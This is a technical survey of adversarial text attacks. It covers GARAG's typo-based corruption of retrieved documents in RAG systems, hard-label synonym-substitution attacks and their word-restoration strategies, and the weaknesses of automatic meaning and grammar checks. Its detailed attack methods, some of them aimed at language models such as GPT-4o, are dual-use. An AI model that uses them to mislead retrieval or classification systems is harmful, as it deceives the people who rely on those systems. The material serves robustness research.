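*Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) applied a genetic search to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, a retriever finds a document relevant to a question, and a language model, called the reader, uses the document to write an answer. The paper's attack, GARAG, adds typos to the document to make it rank above the original and lead the reader to a wrong answer. GARAG never changes the words that contain the correct answer.

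For a question q, an original document d, an altered document d′ and a correct answer a, the attack tries to lower two ratios:

- retrieval: exp(r(d, q)) / exp(r(d′, q)), where r is the retriever's relevance score
- reading: p(a | d′, q) / p(a | d, q), where p is the reader's probability of giving the correct answer

GARAG fixes the share of misspelled words at 20%. It maintains this number through crossover and mutation, so it never has to reject or trim a candidate. In a 100-word document, the search works as follows:

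1. Each of the 25 starting candidates has typos in 20 randomly chosen words.
2. Crossover exchanges 20% of the typos that two parents don't share. If they have five in common, each has 15 others and exchanges three of them, so both children still have 20.
3. Mutation misspells eight clean words and returns eight misspelled words to their original form.
4. The attack ranks parents and children together on both ratios and keeps the best 25. It repeats the process for up to 25 rounds.

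GARAG's mutation step adds typos only to words that have none, so typos don't accumulate in one word over successive rounds. But a single operation can still garble a word badly. GARAG can shuffle a word's inner letters, cut up to three letters from either end, replace a letter with one from a neighboring key, or substitute a common human misspelling. In the published examples, "chorus" became "choruc", which is easy to read, and "Los Angeles Lakers" became "Los Angeles kers", which is harder, but the limit counts each as one changed word.

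The team tested two retrievers and five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions the models had answered correctly from the original documents. Depending on the retriever and model, GARAG pushed both ratios below 1 for 70% to 77% of documents. This standard is easy to meet, since any fall in the correct answer's probability meets the reading goal. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 100% to between 54% and 82%.

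Even that overstates the harm, because a correct answer with extra words doesn't count as an exact match. With one retriever, Mistral gave an exact match only 63% of the time, but its response contained the correct answer 95% of the time. Across all combinations, the response contained it in 77% to 97% of cases. GPT-3.5 did better than the open models, with exact matches in 84% to 88% of cases. All these models are old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

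When Cho and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words, the attack did more harm at lower shares. They suggest that retrievers, which learn from mostly clean text, rank a document with many typos low, so it never reaches the reader model. A tighter limit can therefore help both the attack and the human reader. GARAG's search can't compare different shares because it always misspells 20% of the words. Making 20% a maximum would let it try fewer typos.

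The kind of edit also affects how often an attack succeeds. In tests with one retriever and Llama 2, the standard mix of typos met both goals for 77.5% of documents. Only adding punctuation, up to three marks at the start or end of a word, raised this to 86.7%. This left every letter in place, so the most effective edits were also among the easiest to read. *EmoRAG* (2025) likewise manipulates retrieval with small changes to symbols.

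### Later attacks and other measures of severity

*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025) keeps GARAG's two aims by scoring each candidate passage on its similarity to the question and on how likely it is to produce a wrong answer.

The closest successor to GARAG's fixed allowance is *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which targets the image generator Stable Diffusion. It alters exactly three characters of a prompt, for example changing "bicycle" to "bic)cle". The researchers drop crossover because they think it damages coherence. Mutation either replaces an already altered character with a different one, or alters a new position and restores an old one, so the number of altered characters stays at three.

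The search looks for prompts whose vectors from the generator's text encoder are least similar to the original's. A low similarity score means a strong attack, but it doesn't measure whether a person can still read the prompt. On short prompts, the mutation-only search reduced the similarity to 0.23, compared with 0.52 for the strongest earlier attack tested. The experiments don't include a version with crossover, so they can't show whether leaving it out helped.

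A second stage adds three characters to the end of the prompt, which doubles the total to six and lowers the similarity to 0.19. The short prompts have the form "A photo of" followed by the name of an object. If the name is "hen", the fixed allowance still permits the three replacements needed to erase it, and an image without a hen would then not be an error.

*RAGStress* (2026) grades changes by severity instead of counting them. It prompts the language model Claude 3 Haiku to corrupt documents in four ways, such as inserting a contradiction or altering a number, and to make each corruption subtle, moderate or obvious. Unlike a word count, this can separate a harmless change from a serious one of the same length. But the grade depends on how the model interprets the instruction, so a search can't enforce a severity limit as exactly as a two-word limit.

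## Putting original words back

A text within the change limit can still contain edits that the attack didn't need. Restoration removes them by starting from a text that already fools the victim model and putting original words back as long as the text still fools it. If nine words of a review differ from the original and six can be restored, only three changed words remain.

Trimming also undoes edits, but only to meet a limit, whether or not the remaining edits still work. *SEP-Attack* (2026), an attack meant to transfer from other models to the victim, deliberately replaces words until the text is over its limit, then restores the original words that its confidence scores rank as least important.

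Restoration only puts back words from the original text, so it never raises the perturbation rate. Like trimming, it can still break agreement between words, and none of the restoration steps described below checks grammar.

### Why attacks that see only the label need it

A hard-label attack has access to the victim model's predicted label but not its confidence scores. In the worked example of the 2018 genetic attack, the attack used these scores to choose which of the four candidates to breed from. A hard-label attack would have received the label "negative" for all four, with no basis for choosing among them.

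Once a text is misclassified, its predicted label becomes informative, because undoing an edit may or may not restore the correct label, and either result is useful. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bases its attack on a difference between unaltered and adversarial texts. Most substitutions in an unaltered text leave its label unchanged, whereas a few substitutions in an adversarial text can easily restore the correct label.

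Hard-label attacks therefore usually begin by replacing more words than necessary. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) established this approach. Its attack picks 30% of the words at random and replaces them one by one with random synonyms until the label changes. The synonyms are the original word's 50 nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted vectors, excluding those with a different part of speech.

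The resulting texts are bad. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured a similar random start, without the 30% limit, against a convolutional network. It changed 39% of the words in one-sentence film reviews, and the average similarity to the originals was 0.18. In full-length reviews it changed 31%, with an average similarity of 0.35. A reader would be unlikely to accept such texts, so whether the final text is acceptable depends on how many of the edits the attack can undo.

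The random start also determines whether the attack succeeds. If it never changes the label, there is no adversarial text in which to restore original words. If it does, the attack stays successful because the later steps keep only texts that still fool the model. Attacks that share a random start therefore differ in how readable their texts are but have the same success rate, unless a change limit or similarity threshold disqualifies some of the texts.

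### The order of restoration matters

Suppose a text has three edits that push the victim model toward the wrong label by 10, 5 and 5 points, and the model misclassifies the text if the total is at least 10. The three edits total 20, so the attack can undo any one of them. The order affects how many edits remain: undoing the 10-point edit first means keeping both 5-point edits, while starting with a 5-point edit allows the other to be undone too, leaving only the 10-point edit.

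| | Restore the 10 first | Restore the 5s first |
|---|---|---|
| All edits in place | 20 | 20 |
| After the first restoration | 10, still fools the model | 15, still fools the model |
| After the second restoration | 5, so the attack cancels it | 10, still fools the model |
| Edits that remain | 2 | 1 |

On the first route, the attack ends with two edits it can't undo, although one would have been enough. A text in which no single word can be restored therefore doesn't necessarily have the fewest edits. The gap can be much wider. If one edit is worth 10 and ten others are worth 1 each, undoing the large one first leaves ten edits instead of one.

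If the effects of the edits simply add up, undoing the weakest edits first always leaves the fewest edits. But a hard-label attacker doesn't know how much each edit contributes, and in a neural network the effect of one edit usually depends on the others. Two original words may have to be restored together, because restoring either one alone brings back the correct label. Only testing every combination is certain to find the fewest edits, and 20 edits have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

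Most hard-label attacks start by restoring whichever word brings the text closest to the original. This order can easily leave more edits than necessary. A substitution that badly distorts the meaning may also do the most to mislead the victim model, and an attack that ranks by similarity will try to undo it first. If it succeeds, it may have to keep several milder substitutions instead. The result is not always worse to read, since two mild substitutions may bother a reader less than one harsh one.

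### Restoring first, then breeding

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, which later papers call HLBB, HLGA or HLA, has a restoration step between its random start and its genetic search. The step works as follows:

1. It puts each original word back on its own, with all the other edits in place, and discards the restorations that bring back the correct label.
2. It ranks the remaining restorations by the similarity of the resulting text to the original.
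3. It carries them out cumulatively in that order and stops at the first one that makes the attack fail.

Stopping at the first failure can leave unnecessary edits even where the order does no harm. For example, four edits might be worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, with a threshold of 9 and a similarity ranking in the same order. Undoing the 10-point edit leaves 10 points, but undoing the 6-point edit as well would leave only 4, so the step stops with three edits. Continuing down the list would have removed the 1-point edit too, leaving two edits, though keeping only the 10-point edit would have been best.

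The genetic search that follows can correct some of this. Unlike the 2018 attack, it requires candidates to fool the victim model and uses their similarity to the original text as their fitness.

Mutation picks one of the positions that still had a substitute when the search began. It first tries the original word there and keeps it if the text still fools the victim model. Otherwise it tries every synonym of the original word, drops those that bring back the correct label, and uses the one that gives the highest similarity, as long as similarity doesn't fall. Because the synonyms always come from the original word's list, repeated mutation can't cause semantic drift.

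The first population contains one mutated text for each substituted position. In every later round, the attack draws two parents and mixes them word by word, repeating this 29 times. Each child must also fool the victim. The 2018 attack had no such test after crossover, but the test checks only the label, not grammar. A child then mutates at one random position, unless that position already holds its original word. The fittest text goes into the next round unchanged. The search runs for up to 100 rounds and mutates each position at most 25 times.

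Mutation in this search never changes a word outside the first set of positions, so candidates can only lose edits or exchange them for better ones.

However, selection only slightly favors the better parents. A candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^z, where z is its similarity score, so a candidate with a score of 0.9 is e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.6. Most of the improvement probably comes from mutation and from carrying the fittest text over to the next generation.

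A single mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and up to 50 for its synonyms, so a round with 29 children can take about 1,500. Many later studies allow 1,000 queries for the whole attack.

Maheshwary and colleagues ran the attack on BERT with and without each of its two main steps. The table gives the share of words changed, with the similarity score in parentheses.

| Steps after the random start | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Entailment |
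|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% (0.60) | 24.3% (0.57) | 34.6% (0.22) |
| Restoration only | 6.0% (0.80) | 9.7% (0.74) | 21.0% (0.26) |
| Genetic search only | 4.2% (0.81) | 7.2% (0.74) | 18.0% (0.37) |
| Both | 3.1% (0.89) | 6.7% (0.80) | 16.7% (0.45) |

(The 34.6% for entailment is higher than the 30% that the random start is supposed to allow, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

The simple restoration step alone achieves about four-fifths of the total reduction in changed words. The genetic search without this step achieves slightly more, but its mutation step also restores words, so this result doesn't show how a search with no restoration would perform. The search was at least five times slower without the simple restoration step.

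The full attack left fewer edits than TextFooler, which uses confidence scores. On film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 90% to 1.1%, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. On news stories, the full attack changed 12.2% of the words and raised grammatical errors by 0.74%, compared with 22.0% and 1.58% for TextFooler. On entailment, it raised grammatical errors by 3.7%, compared with 9.7%. These averages exclude texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

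In one published example, the premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the hypothesis says that after 90 minutes of travel "we could arrive at larger ski resorts". The attack changed one word, "ski", to "skating". BERT switched from "entailment" to "neutral", which is arguably the correct label for the new hypothesis.

### Restoring one word and searching again

The methods so far keep the other substitutions fixed while they put a word back, but TAMPERS, the attack in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), lets them change. It uses the victim model's confidence scores, so it isn't a hard-label attack.

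For every content word, the attack collects up to 50 substitutes from WordNet and HowNet. A word's importance is the largest drop in the probability of the true label that any one of its substitutes causes:

S(wₙ) = max over substitutes v of [P(y | x) − P(y | x with v in place of wₙ)].

The attack then inserts the strongest substitute for each word, starting with the most important word, until the text fools the victim model. If this takes K substitutions, the attack restores the least important of the K original words and runs a genetic search over substitutes for the other K − 1. If the search finds a text that fools the model, the attack restores the next least important word and searches again. It stops when a search fails and returns the last text that fooled the model.

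The new search is essential because restoring the last inserted word only brings back the text from one step earlier, which the victim had classified correctly. If the effects of the edits simply added up, even the new search could never succeed, because every position already has its strongest substitute. All the gains must therefore come from combinations of substitutes that work better together than one would expect from their separate scores.

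The fixed order limits what the attack can find, because it tries only one of the K ways to leave out one of K words before stopping. In the example with 10, 5 and 5 points, though, the order is right, because the attack would never undo the strongest edit first.

Each search starts from scratch and runs for up to 100 generations, with ten candidates in each. This takes many queries, which Zhao and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. The method is still fast for a genetic attack because it searches only a few positions. It took an average of 98 seconds per film review, compared with 2,477 seconds for the 2018 genetic attack.

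Against BERT, the method changed 2.3% of the words in film reviews and succeeded 99.6% of the time. TextFooler changed 8.7%, and PWWS, the WordNet attack, changed 5.1%. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, it changed 10.1%, while BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, changed 14.0%. But the similarity scores of these two attacks on SST-2 were practically the same, 0.849 and 0.850. On another set of short reviews, the 2018 attack changed 14.5% of the words and the new one 8.3%, yet the 2018 attack had the slightly higher similarity, 0.865 compared with 0.859. (It also succeeded much less often.)

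The method chooses substitutes by their effect on the victim model and has no term for similarity, so each edit can do more damage to the text. In one example, it changes a single word of 17, turning "a good film with a solid pedigree" into "a harmless film with a solid pedigree". In a longer review, "a masterful production" becomes "a tyrannical preparation". Of three changes to a restaurant review, two are ungrammatical: "the snacks is overpriced" and "I've coming to this place twice". In the first, the attack replaced "food" with "snacks" but kept "is".

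### Ranking the words again after every restoration

HQA-Attack returns to the hard-label setting and changes how restoration picks the next word. Let x be the original text, x′ the current adversarial text, and x′(wᵢ) the same text with the original word wᵢ back in its place. The attack restores the word

w* = argmax over wᵢ of Sim(x, x′(wᵢ)) · C(x′(wᵢ)),

where Sim is the similarity score and C is 1 if the text still fools the victim and 0 if it doesn't. It then computes all the similarities again for the new text and repeats the choice. It stops when C is 0 for every remaining word.

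Liu and colleagues object that earlier attacks compute the similarities only once per round. Restoring any word changes the benefit of restoring the others, so a ranking made at the start soon becomes inaccurate.

To illustrate the difference with invented scores, suppose an attack has turned "a dull high school comedy" into "a tedious tall academy comedy", which has a similarity of 0.60 to the original.

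| Word restored | Similarity if restored first | Similarity if restored after "school" |
|---|---|---|
| school | 0.75 | – |
| dull | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| high | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The fixed order restores "school", then "dull", then "high". Restoring "high" alone helps little, because "high academy" isn't a phrase people use. Once "school" is back, restoring "high" completes "high school" and becomes the best choice. If the victim model is wrong as long as any one edit remains, the fixed order ends with "a dull tall school comedy". Ranking the remaining words again after restoring "school" leads to "a tedious high school comedy", which has the same number of edits and reads far better.

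The new ranking doesn't solve the problem of the edits worth 10, 5 and 5, because it still ranks by similarity and not by effect on the victim. If undoing the edit worth 10 gives the most similar text, HQA-Attack undoes it and is left with two edits. When restoring a word makes the attack fail, HQA-Attack moves on to the next word in the ranking instead of stopping, so it does guarantee that none of the remaining edits can be undone on its own without the attack failing.

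Ranking the words takes no queries, because the attacker runs the sentence encoder. Each check of whether a text still fools the victim takes one query. If the text has n changed words and the first choice works every time, restoring them all takes n queries. If only the last word in the ranking works each time, it takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 queries. Restoring 20 changed words therefore takes between 20 and 210 queries. A method with a fixed order needs at most 40, because it tests each word once alone and once in sequence.

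After restoration, HQA-Attack looks for better substitutes for the words that are still changed:

1. It tries five random synonyms of the original word and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity while the text still fools the victim.
2. It compares this word with five of its own synonyms to estimate in which direction of the vector space similarity rises.
3. From the original word's synonyms, it picks the one that lies most nearly in that direction and still fools the victim.

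The attack then starts again from the original text and inserts the new substitutes one by one until the victim model makes a mistake. This can also reduce the number of edits, because the text may fool the model before all the substitutes are in. The attack repeats this cycle and returns the successful text it has found that is most similar to the original.

The following results are for attacks on BERT with 1,000 queries per text. Both attacks began with the same random start.

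| Texts | Maheshwary and colleagues: words changed (similarity) | HQA-Attack: words changed (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 14.5% (0.63) | 11.1% (0.74) |
| News stories | 17.8% (0.61) | 11.0% (0.74) |
| Yelp reviews | 10.4% (0.72) | 6.8% (0.82) |
| Long film reviews | 5.6% (0.83) | 3.6% (0.89) |

Removing the restoration step from HQA-Attack raised the share of changed words in long film reviews from 3.3% to 17.2% and lowered similarity from 0.93 to 0.73 in attacks on a convolutional network. In short reviews, the share rose only from 11.2% to 12.6%. A random start changes many more words in a long text, so restoration has more original words to put back.

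Most of that benefit would come from any reasonable restoration step. To test the new ranking separately, Liu and colleagues put it into LeapAttack, an earlier hard-label attack that also restores words. The change lowered the share of changed words by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points across five datasets and raised similarity by 0.003 to 0.028. The fixed order is inaccurate, as they argue, but correcting it accounts for only a small part of HQA-Attack's lead.

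### Learning which edits matter

TextHacker tackles the order problem more directly, by estimating how much each edit matters from the labels alone. It keeps a table of weights for the positions in the text and their possible substitutes. In each step it selects up to five changed words, preferring those in positions with low weights. It restores each word to the original or swaps it for another of its four synonyms, and accepts the result only if the victim model still misclassifies the text. The weights of the positions involved fall if the result is accepted and rise if the correct label returns, which makes the attack less likely to select those positions again.

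In the example with 10, 5 and 5, undoing both 5s leaves the model fooled, so both lose weight. Undoing the 10 and a 5 together restores the correct label, so both gain weight. After several such tests, the 10 has the highest weight. If the attack does undo the 10 too early in one text, another text in its population of four may still contain that edit, and crossover can bring it back.

TextHacker changed 3.4% of the words when attacking BERT on film reviews with 2,000 queries. Without the weights, it changed 6.2%. A version that could only restore original words, not try other synonyms, changed 5.3% and had a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the full attack. Restoration therefore works better when the attack can also swap the remaining substitutes for other synonyms.

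In the same test, the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues changed more words (4.8%) but had a higher similarity (0.85). Each attack did better on the measure it uses as its fitness, which is similarity for theirs and the number of changed words for TextHacker. TextHacker increased grammatical errors slightly less, by 0.4% compared with 0.6%.

*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler method. It sets the order for restoring words once per round and stops at the first restoration that makes the attack fail. It then looks for substitutes closer to the original words, rebuilds the text from the original, and repeats. It changed 5.3% of the words in Yelp reviews and 2.5% in long film reviews, with similarity scores of 0.84 and 0.91. In one of its entailment examples, "a dog waterskiing" became "a pups waterskiing". Restoration can't repair this error because "pups" is the only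 edit left, and undoing it would make the attack fail.

Results from different papers aren't comparable even when the victim and dataset have the same names, so these figures don't show an improvement over HQA-Attack, although they look better. The original paper on the attack by Maheshwary's team reports that it changed 6.4% of the words in Yelp reviews when attacking BERT, while the SSPAttack paper reports 7.0% for the same attack and the HQA-Attack paper reports 10.4%. Differences in the query budget, and in which queries count toward it, could explain much of the spread.

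### Small query budgets

Restoring original words takes queries, so an attack that runs out of them returns a text with edits it could have undone. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested hard-label attacks on BERT with budgets as small as 50 queries, including those used by the random start. In each cell, the first figure is the share of words changed and the second is the rise in grammatical errors.

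| Texts and budget | Maheshwary and colleagues | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, 50 queries | 31.0%, 2.98% | 25.2%, 2.31% | 14.0%, 1.47% |
| Short film reviews, 150 queries | 24.1%, 1.88% | 14.4%, 1.51% | 12.1%, 0.88% |
| Long film reviews, 400 queries | 22.9%, 2.42% | 17.9%, 2.07% | 4.2%, 0.49% |
| Long film reviews, 1,000 queries | 18.8%, 2.29% | 10.1%, 1.15% | 3.7%, 0.47% |

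The team's own attack, LBA, also starts with random substitutions and then puts words back. The team criticizes earlier methods for a general form of the order problem. Those methods settle one position at a time and don't revisit it, which leaves them fewer positions to change and prevents them from reaching some good solutions. LBA can edit any position from the random start again, even one it has restored. In the example, it could put the 10 back in and then remove the two 5s.

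LBA saves queries by screening candidates before it shows them to the victim. In each step it replaces one word with a random synonym and computes

α = min(1, π(x′)g(x | x′) / π(x)g(x′ | x)),

where x is the current text here and x′ the new candidate. The score π is higher for texts of better quality and for edits in positions that have often changed the label, and g depends on how similar the texts are to the original. The attack queries the victim only if α exceeds a random number. Worse candidates sometimes pass, which lets the search leave a dead end. This is a version of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly.

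The quality score gives a weight of 0.5 to reducing the number of changed words, 0.25 to similarity, 0.15 to avoiding new grammatical errors and 0.1 to perplexity. As printed, the perplexity term wrongly rewards less fluent texts, though it has the smallest weight.

With 150 queries on short reviews, LBA and HQA-Attack had the same similarity, 0.87, so LBA's advantage there is mostly in grammar and the number of changes. Its lead is much larger when queries are scarce or texts are long. With GPT-4o as the victim and a budget of 50 queries, LBA changed 19.8% of the words in short reviews and HQA-Attack changed 31.8%, both far more than most change limits allow.

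Small query budgets also make altered text harder for people to label correctly. Ten volunteers in Guo and colleagues' study labeled short reviews that HQA-Attack had altered with 100 queries, and 65.2% of their labels were correct. The figure for LBA's texts was only slightly higher, at 70.4%. In Liu and colleagues' own study of HQA-Attack, whose main experiments allowed 1,000 queries, 87.4% of labels were correct. The two studies used different volunteers and reviews, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

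### Starting from the original instead

An attack that starts from the unaltered text and makes few edits does not need to put original words back. *LimeAttack* (2023) takes this approach, which it calls "inside-to-outside". It uses a local explanation method to estimate each word's importance and then searches for substitutes.

*PivotAttack* looks for a small group of words that keeps the victim's prediction the same when other words change. It leaves the group intact, masks other words at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. If the label nearly always does, the attack targets that group. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it took both "great" and "character" to keep the label the same. Like the random start, the attack gets information from heavily damaged texts, but it uses them only as probes and makes its edits in the original, so it never has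 to repair a damaged text.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, compared both kinds of attack under the same rules: at most 10% of the words changed, a similarity of at least 0.9, and a limit of 1,000 queries. One victim was the language model Qwen2.5, used either as it was (zero-shot) or fine-tuned for the task. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | Starting text | Zero-shot, short reviews | Zero-shot, Yelp | Fine-tuned, short reviews | Fine-tuned, Yelp |
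|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | Random substitutions | 18.5% | 16.1% | 37.5% | 61.3% |
| SSPAttack | Random substitutions | 10.6% | 14.7% | 23.9% | 38.5% |
| TextHacker | Random substitutions | 17.1% | 13.4% | 18.7% | 32.0% |
| LimeAttack | Original | 47.2% | 38.3% | 22.9% | 16.2% |

With no limits on its edits, HQA-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on short reviews to 1%. Under these rules, it succeeds on fewer than half of them, because many of its texts still have too many changes after restoration or score too low on similarity.

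Neither starting point is better in general. LimeAttack does best against the zero-shot model and HQA-Attack does best against the fine-tuned one, but the paper doesn't explain why. The starting text can't fully explain the difference, because LeapAttack also begins with random substitutions and succeeded on 34.6% of short reviews against the zero-shot model.

The attacks also fail on different texts, so Chen and colleagues run them in sequence. HQA-Attack goes first, then VIWHard, which picks out important words with a separate model, and then TextHacker. Each starts from the original text, and the total budget stays the same. The sequence succeeded on 42.0% of short reviews against the fine-tuned model and 48.7% against the zero-shot one. One text that passed both rules begins "coldly are now two signs", in which any reader would notice the one wrong word.

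All these methods need a text whose words line up with those of the original, because otherwise the attacker can't tell which word to put back where. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes a hard-label attack that gives up this alignment. It rewrites whole sentences to mislead systems that retrieve evidence and then draw a conclusion from it. An attacker could still put back whole original sentences, but not single words.

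## Checking grammar, fluency and meaning, and whether readers agree

Restoring original words reduces the number of substitutions, but one bad substitution can still make a sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. Most attacks therefore test substitutions as they make them. A person can't check thousands of candidates, so these tests are automatic, and each one passes some sentences that a reader would reject.

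### How the automatic tests work and fail

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee, examines the tests by sorting the substitutes in altered news stories by their relation to the original word. It uses WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense. For example, "recommend" is a synonym of "commend" when it means to express a good opinion, and of "urge" when it means to push for something. Only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it".

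PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet without matching the sense of the original word, and it has no other test of meaning or grammar. Of 26,600 words it replaced, about 20% received a synonym in the right sense and 75% received one in a different sense. For example, it changed "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

**Word-vector tests** come in two forms. Some attacks set a maximum distance and others a minimum cosine, but for vectors u and v of length 1 the two are equivalent, as Morris and colleagues show:

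‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.5 allows a distance of 1. The maximum distance of 0.5 in the description of the 2018 genetic attack corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. (Morris and colleagues give 0.75 for that attack, which is correct if 0.5 limits the squared distance.)

TextFooler's test accepted a change from arthritis patients "in Singapore" to bursitis patients "in Malaysia". People write about neighboring countries in similar sentences, so the names have similar vectors, and counter-fitting doesn't separate them because they aren't antonyms.

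Chiang and Lee measured how well a cosine threshold separates synonyms in the right sense from other words. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Words to separate from synonyms in the right sense | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in a different sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the original word | 0.433 |

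The threshold works well against antonyms and unrelated words. It does worse than guessing on other forms of the same word, such as "marketed" for "market", because these tend to lie closer to the original than its synonyms do. Raising the threshold therefore removes many good synonyms before it removes the wrong verb forms.

A part-of-speech test passed TextFooler's change of "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" because the new words are still an adverb and an adjective. TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so in a story about a rocket, "the first launch date" became "the first began timeline".

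The 2018 attack used a language-model score based on only one word of context on either side, and the ungrammatical phrase "the one part I regarded slightly funny" passed. A score that used more context would catch more grammatical errors but not changes of meaning, since "a winter's day" is as good English as "a summer's day".

**Masked language models** such as BERT, which are trained to predict hidden words, can supply the substitutes. An attack can hide a word and take BERT's top predictions for the gap, or leave the word visible and take the words BERT ranks highest at that position. These substitutes often fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, BAE changed "workers at Turner Newall", a company, to "workers at Turner network".

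Chiang and Lee found that 30 candidate replacements from counter-fitted vectors included an average of 1.2 synonyms for any sense of the original word. BERT's candidates included 0.4 with the word hidden and 0.7 with it visible, as well as an occasional antonym. Chiang and Lee counted only words that WordNet groups together as synonyms, which is a strict standard because the groups are small. "I highly endorse it" would count as a failure, although it reads better than "I highly commend it". They also didn't ask people to judge the words outside WordNet's groups.

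Even so, a list with so few synonyms needs a very accurate filter. Suppose a filter keeps all 1.2 synonyms and rejects 90% of the other 28.8 candidates. About 2.9 of the others remain, so about 70% of the words that pass are not synonyms. The attack then picks the word that misleads the victim most, and a word that changes the meaning has a good chance of doing that.

Sentence encoders are supposed to catch such changes by comparing whole passages. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news stories and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. TextFooler's encoder test accepted a description of a film as "always watchable yet just memorable",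 although the original said "hardly memorable".

Two existing encoders trained specifically on sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better than the Universal Sentence Encoder did, but the one that Chiang and Lee tested on word senses still couldn't separate right senses from wrong ones well. Two other general-purpose encoders, one smaller than the Universal Sentence Encoder and one larger, did little better. Using the whole text instead of a 15-word window made the problem worse, because the unchanged words raised every score.

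The thresholds vary widely between attacks. TFAdjusted in the table is a stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Minimum cosine between words | Minimum sentence similarity | Reference text for the sentence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | Original |
| BERT-Attack | None | 0.7 or lower | Original |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | Previous version |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | Original |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | Original |

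These attacks don't all use the same encoder, so a higher threshold isn't always stricter. BAE also applies its 0.936 threshold to one edit at a time, so small losses of meaning can accumulate.

**Grammar checkers** look for known kinds of error. LanguageTool, a free program, combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics on unusual word sequences and a language model for words that people often confuse. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text, so it missed more than three-quarters of the wrong verbs. It reported no errors in "the computes giant plans to has its biggest headcount since 1991".

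Grammar checkers are written to catch common human mistakes and can miss unusual ones. An attack tries many word forms and can return any that the checker misses, so a checker that works well on student essays may do badly on adversarial text. Chiang and Lee recommend testing a constraint on deliberately abnormal sentences before relying on it.

### How the question changes the answer

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar 100 altered reviews were to their originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23. The researchers described this as a small difference, although it is closer to the middle of the scale (2.5) than to "very similar".

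The two results are compatible. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a reader can recognize a complaint even if some details have changed.

TextFooler did even better in the paper that introduced it, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). Judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment. Judges also rated the grammar of the altered texts close to that of the originals.

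Morris and colleagues thought it was a mistake to ask judges how similar two sentences are, because sentences that share most of their words look similar even if one contradicts the other. A ready-made questionnaire on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they hired their judges, asks this question. They instead asked whether people agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each pair, with the texts shown side by side and the differences highlighted.

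The average was 2.70 for the genetic attack and 3.28 for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues had proposed a minimum of 4, which means "agree". The table converts the answers to a common scale, on which 1 is the best possible result and "agree" is 0.75.

| Attack and texts | Question | Average answer | Converted to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, long film reviews | How similar? (1 to 4, lower is better) | 2.23 | 0.59 |
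| Genetic attack, long film reviews | Is the meaning preserved? (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 0.43 |
| TextFooler, short film reviews | Similar, ambiguous or dissimilar? | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TextFooler, short film reviews | Is the meaning preserved? (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 0.59 |

The drop is large for both attacks, but the wording of the question may not explain all of it. The studies used different judges, and TextFooler's own evaluation used film reviews altered to fool a different victim model. No one asked the same people both questions about the same texts. The judges also often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a pair.

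Asking readers whether the meaning is preserved is still a better test of an attack than asking how similar the two texts are. Every word the attack leaves unchanged raises the similarity rating, much as it does a sentence encoder's score.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, which found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 32% of the genetic attack's texts and 50% of TextFooler's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328. One example is "i can't compares friday after next to them". Since LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms, the true figures are probably higher.

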